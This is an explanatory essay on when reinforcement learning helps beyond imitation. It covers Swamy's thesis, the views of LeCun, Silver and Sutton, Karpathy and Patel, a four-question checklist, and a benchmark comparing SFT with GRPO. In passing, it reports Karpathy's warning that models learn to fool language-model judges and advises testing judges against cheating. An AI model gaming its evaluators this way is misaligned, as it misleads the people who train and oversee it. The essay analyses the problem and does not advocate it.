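A learner may also need to make its own attempts because it gets into situations that the demonstrations never show. In his doctoral thesis, *Efficient Interactive Learning*, Swamy (2026) works out when this makes interaction necessary and when interaction is sufficient. In one of his examples, the expert always stays on a path along a cliff. A learner that takes one wrong step falls and stays at the bottom, receiving a penalty of 1 for every remaining step.

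Suppose the task has T steps and the learner falls with probability q on the first step, but otherwise makes no mistakes. Its average error per step is q/T on the expert's path, because the expert never falls and so is never at the bottom. The average rises to about q in the learner's own attempts, since a fall on the first step spoils nearly the whole attempt.

| | Measured error per step | Chance of falling | Expected cost over 100 steps |
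|---|---|---|---|
| Measured on the expert's path | 0.001 | 10% | 10 |
| Measured on the learner's attempts | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

The loss can therefore differ a hundredfold for the same measured error. Swamy proves that the quadratic growth in loss that Ross and Bagnell described can affect any method that matches the expert only in situations the expert visited. If the method compares the learner's own attempts with the expert's, the loss grows only in proportion to T.

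Foster et al.'s guarantee, which doesn't get worse as tasks get longer, applies only when the learner could copy the expert exactly. When it can't, practice may be the only way to find out what happens after it makes a mistake.

Practice doesn't make a mistake reversible, though. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a customer's files can't restore them, however it was trained. If a learner can slip at any step of the cliff path, its total loss still grows quadratically with T unless its error rate per step falls as T increases. To keep the loss from growing faster than T, that rate has to fall in proportion to 1/T. Interaction is enough when mistakes are recoverable, as when a model that has added before multiplying can cross out the line and start again. More precisely, Swamy shows that interaction works if some policy performs about as well as the expert and could recover from the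 learner's mistakes, and the learner can stay close to that policy.

These results are about interaction, which doesn't require an external reward. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the method Swamy mainly studies, the learner infers a reward from demonstrations by looking for what separates the expert's behaviour from its own. It then practises to increase that reward. This can require a huge search, since a sequence of H two-way choices has 2<sup>H</sup> possible outcomes. Swamy makes the search exponentially faster by starting the learner's attempts from points along the expert's demonstrations, so the learner only has to explore near them.

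### What LeCun, Silver and Sutton, and Karpathy think

LeCun wants machines to do most of this exploring by predicting the results of actions instead of trying them. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses his proposal for a *world model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and an imagined action. Given a goal, the machine searches for a sequence of actions that the world model predicts will reach it. It can do this in a new situation without first failing there thousands of times. LeCun adds in his 2022 slides that the plans can then serve as training targets for a faster policy that acts without planning.

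In other talks, LeCun has advised abandoning reinforcement learning in favour of this kind of planning. He would use reinforcement learning only when a plan doesn't have the predicted result, to correct the world model or the part of the system that predicts future costs. He doesn't think demonstrations are the solution either. He told Manyika that paying experts to write answers gets ridiculously expensive as the range of questions grows, and that there are always unusual questions the training missed.

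Planning is only as good as the world model's predictions. A search through many plans will tend to find those that the model wrongly predicts will succeed, just as optimising a learned reward tends to find outputs that the reward scores too highly. For a coding agent, running a program usually takes fewer resources than predicting what it would do, and is more accurate. LeCun's case is stronger for robots, where real attempts are slow and can break things.

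David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data can bring a system to roughly human competence in many areas but not much beyond. The data doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made, so they think the system has to act, see what happens and learn from rewards that depend on events in the world instead of a person's opinion of its plans. They don't consider a single reward at the end of a long attempt ideal, and they also want agents to learn value functions and world models, so their position is closer to LeCun's than the slogans suggest.

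In his well-known essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argues that methods which exploit more computation eventually beat those that build in human knowledge. Rogers (2026) reports in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that Sutton said in September 2025 that whether language models are an example of this is an interesting question. They use massive computation but also a lot of human knowledge.

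Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, borrows a comparison of human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but may be needed to reach something better. He notes that AlphaZero, which learned without human games, needed much more computation than AlphaGo, which used them. He concedes that the eventual successors of language models will probably learn the way Sutton describes.

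Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that reinforcement learning is "terrible", but that everything before it was much worse. He objects that a long attempt earns one final reward, which training spreads over every token, including the wrong turns. He compared this to sucking supervision through a straw. Judging individual steps would give more detailed feedback, but he warned that models learn to fool the language models that act as judges. He still considers reinforcement learning an advance on imitation, because a model can find solutions that its demonstrators never wrote down. He expects something better to replace the current method.

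### A slow outer loop and a fast learner

In June 2026, Patel estimated that a person sees and hears about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference. (At 10 trillion tokens, the ratio is 50,000, and it reaches a million at 200 trillion.)

The reply *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* argues that the gap measures "the wrong loop". On this view, the outer loop of training can be extremely wasteful and still be worth running if it produces a model that learns quickly within an episode. This is because developers run the outer loop once, and users benefit from the fast learning every time they give the model a new task.

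Suppose training takes N samples and produces a model that can learn a new task from n examples in its context, where training separately for that task would take m. For K tasks, the general model needs fewer samples in total when

$$N+Kn<Km,\quad\text{or}\quad K>\frac{N}{m-n}$$

If N is a billion, n is 10 and m is 100,000, the general model needs less data in total after about 10,000 tasks. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends on the model learning new tasks from few examples, and on those tasks being numerous and different from the ones in training.

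People also learn quickly partly because of what they already know. A 2026 LessWrong post cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues in which people played a simple platform game. When the researchers disguised the ladders, monsters and other familiar objects, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to more than 20. The post concludes that much of the gap in learning speed between people and machines comes from comparing people, who have prior experience, with machines that have none.

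In the comments, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with a driving system's training data is unfair. But he argues that no existing general algorithm could drive as well as a person after 18 years of varied experience and 30 hours of driving practice. Patel similarly objects that people who already have an education don't need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language, whereas models still need enormous amounts of data for each new skill.

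What a model learns within an episode also has to last beyond it. Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, quotes Patel's complaint that language models don't get better over time as a human employee would. Patel finds that when he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions start out bad and improve once he has rewritten a few paragraphs, but by the next session the model has lost what it learned about his style. A longer context or a file of notes may help, but it is an open question whether either can replace updating the weights.

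Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dilemma for developers who train models in advance to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. If models will soon learn on the job, this training is pointless. If they won't, human-level AI is not close. But training in advance may be how a model acquires the ability to learn on the job. After the Sutton interview, Patel himself suggested a version of this in which the model can call supervised fine-tuning as a tool and outer-loop reinforcement learning rewards it for teaching itself well.

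### Four conditions to check

These arguments suggest four questions that developers can test before they spend much on reinforcement learning:

1. **Are good demonstrations missing?** Fine-tune on the best available demonstrations and measure what the model still gets wrong.
2. **Can someone or something judge the outcome reliably?** Check the judge on the kind of attempts that training will produce, including attempts to cheat.
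3. **Does the model reach situations that the demonstrations miss?** Compare how well it continues an expert's partial solution with how well it continues its own.
4. **Does the model already succeed sometimes?** Sample as many attempts per problem as the training budget allows and count the successes.

The case for reinforcement learning is strongest when all four answers are yes. If the model never succeeds, it first needs demonstrations, easier problems or partial credit. If it reaches unfamiliar situations but a good teacher is available, on-policy distillation may be more efficient than training on a reward. Without a reliable judge, more training can make the model worse.

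| Task | Good demonstrations missing? | Reliable judge? | Unfamiliar situations? | Some success already? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | above human level | yes, the rules | yes | yes, in self-play |
| Formal mathematical proof | for unsolved problems | yes, a proof checker | yes | on easier problems |
| Essay writing | seldom | partly | sometimes | yes |
| Month-long project | usually | seldom, and late | yes | rarely |

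Go meets all four conditions, at least for a developer who wants to go beyond human play. DeepMind trained a network on human games to compare it with AlphaGo Zero. That network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within a day of starting from random play. This is the best evidence for Silver and Sutton's view, though few tasks have exact rules and an equally strong opponent always available. Self-play also took a lot of practice. Byrnes puts AlphaZero's training at 40 million games and says this number still matters even if later systems can simulate most of their games internally.

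**Mathematical proof** comes close when the proof is in a formal language that a program can check line by line. Silver and Sutton use DeepMind's AlphaProof as an example. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by practising with a checker. The human proofs made early success possible, and the checker let the system improve beyond them. Like the search in AlphaGo Zero, the checker mainly supplies results of computation that the model couldn't do reliably alone. The case for reinforcement learning is weaker for proofs in ordinary prose, because somebody has to judge the argument.

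**Essay writing** has plenty of demonstrations, and models already write acceptable essays, so imitation can teach much of the task. Reinforcement learning may still help if readers find it easier to recognise a good essay than to write one. The gains on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard suggest that it does, but language models judged those tests, and readers may not prefer the same essays. Readers also disagree with each other. A majority may prefer essay A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no single score per essay can reproduce the votes. Swamy's thesis addresses this problem by training models directly against pairwise preferences.

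**Month-long projects** have the greatest need for a method beyond imitation, but they are also the least suited to reinforcement learning. Imitation falls short because the finished report or product shows little of the work behind it, such as abandoned plans and conversations with colleagues. Reinforcement learning is difficult because the result may be unclear for months. In *the next paradigm*, Patel gives the example of helping a candidate win an election, where nobody can rerun the campaign thousands of times in parallel to find out which decision mattered. If a model completes 1% of such projects, all 16 attempts in most groups of 16 would fail, so 16 months of work would produce no update.

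For projects like this, developers can train on shorter tasks with results they can check, and hope the skills carry over. They can also give feedback at intermediate stages, or rely on the model to learn from its mistakes during the project. The argument about the outer loop matters most here, because an agent that learns within an episode can use a month of observations instead of a single reward at the end.

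### A benchmark that demonstrations nearly solved

Testing whether good demonstrations would have been enough requires comparing a reinforcement-trained model with one trained on such demonstrations, not just with its base model. Sagtani and Garg (2026) made this comparison in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Each of their tasks describes a faulty AI training run, with its settings and log extracts. The model being tested has to identify the fault, calculate certain quantities and correct the settings, and a program gives partial credit for each part.

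They had planned to compare SFT with GRPO, but in a pilot, one pass through 1,200 demonstrations nearly solved the benchmark while 15 steps of GRPO did almost nothing. They therefore changed the question to what GRPO adds after SFT, and fixed the analysis in writing before the main run. These are the average scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, out of 100:

| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks with unfamiliar wording and variants |
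|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| GRPO only | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| SFT only | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 83.0 | 85.8 |

On the hard tasks chosen for the main test, GRPO added 0.22 points to the score after SFT, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.51, so the data are consistent with no gain. On the unfamiliar variants it added 0.33 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.68.

SFT left about 17 points to gain on the hard tasks, but the remaining errors were mostly mistakes that the model repeated. Of the 160 hard tasks it hadn't fully solved, 95 got the same score on all three test attempts. GRPO gets no signal from a group of identical scores, and Sagtani and Garg offer this as a likely explanation but haven't tested it directly. If they're right, GRPO can correct a mistake only if the model already avoids it sometimes, which a high average score doesn't guarantee.

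The GRPO run was small, with 60 steps, a low learning rate and 7,680 rollouts in total. The same settings improved the untrained model by only 1.6 points on the hard tasks, so they may have been too weak to show what reinforcement learning can do. Sagtani and Garg also used one small model, one algorithm and one training run per method, so their intervals reflect the choice of test tasks but not variation between training runs.

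The demonstrations, however, were as good as they could be, because the program that created each faulty training run also supplied the correct answer. An engineer facing a real fault has to find the answer first.
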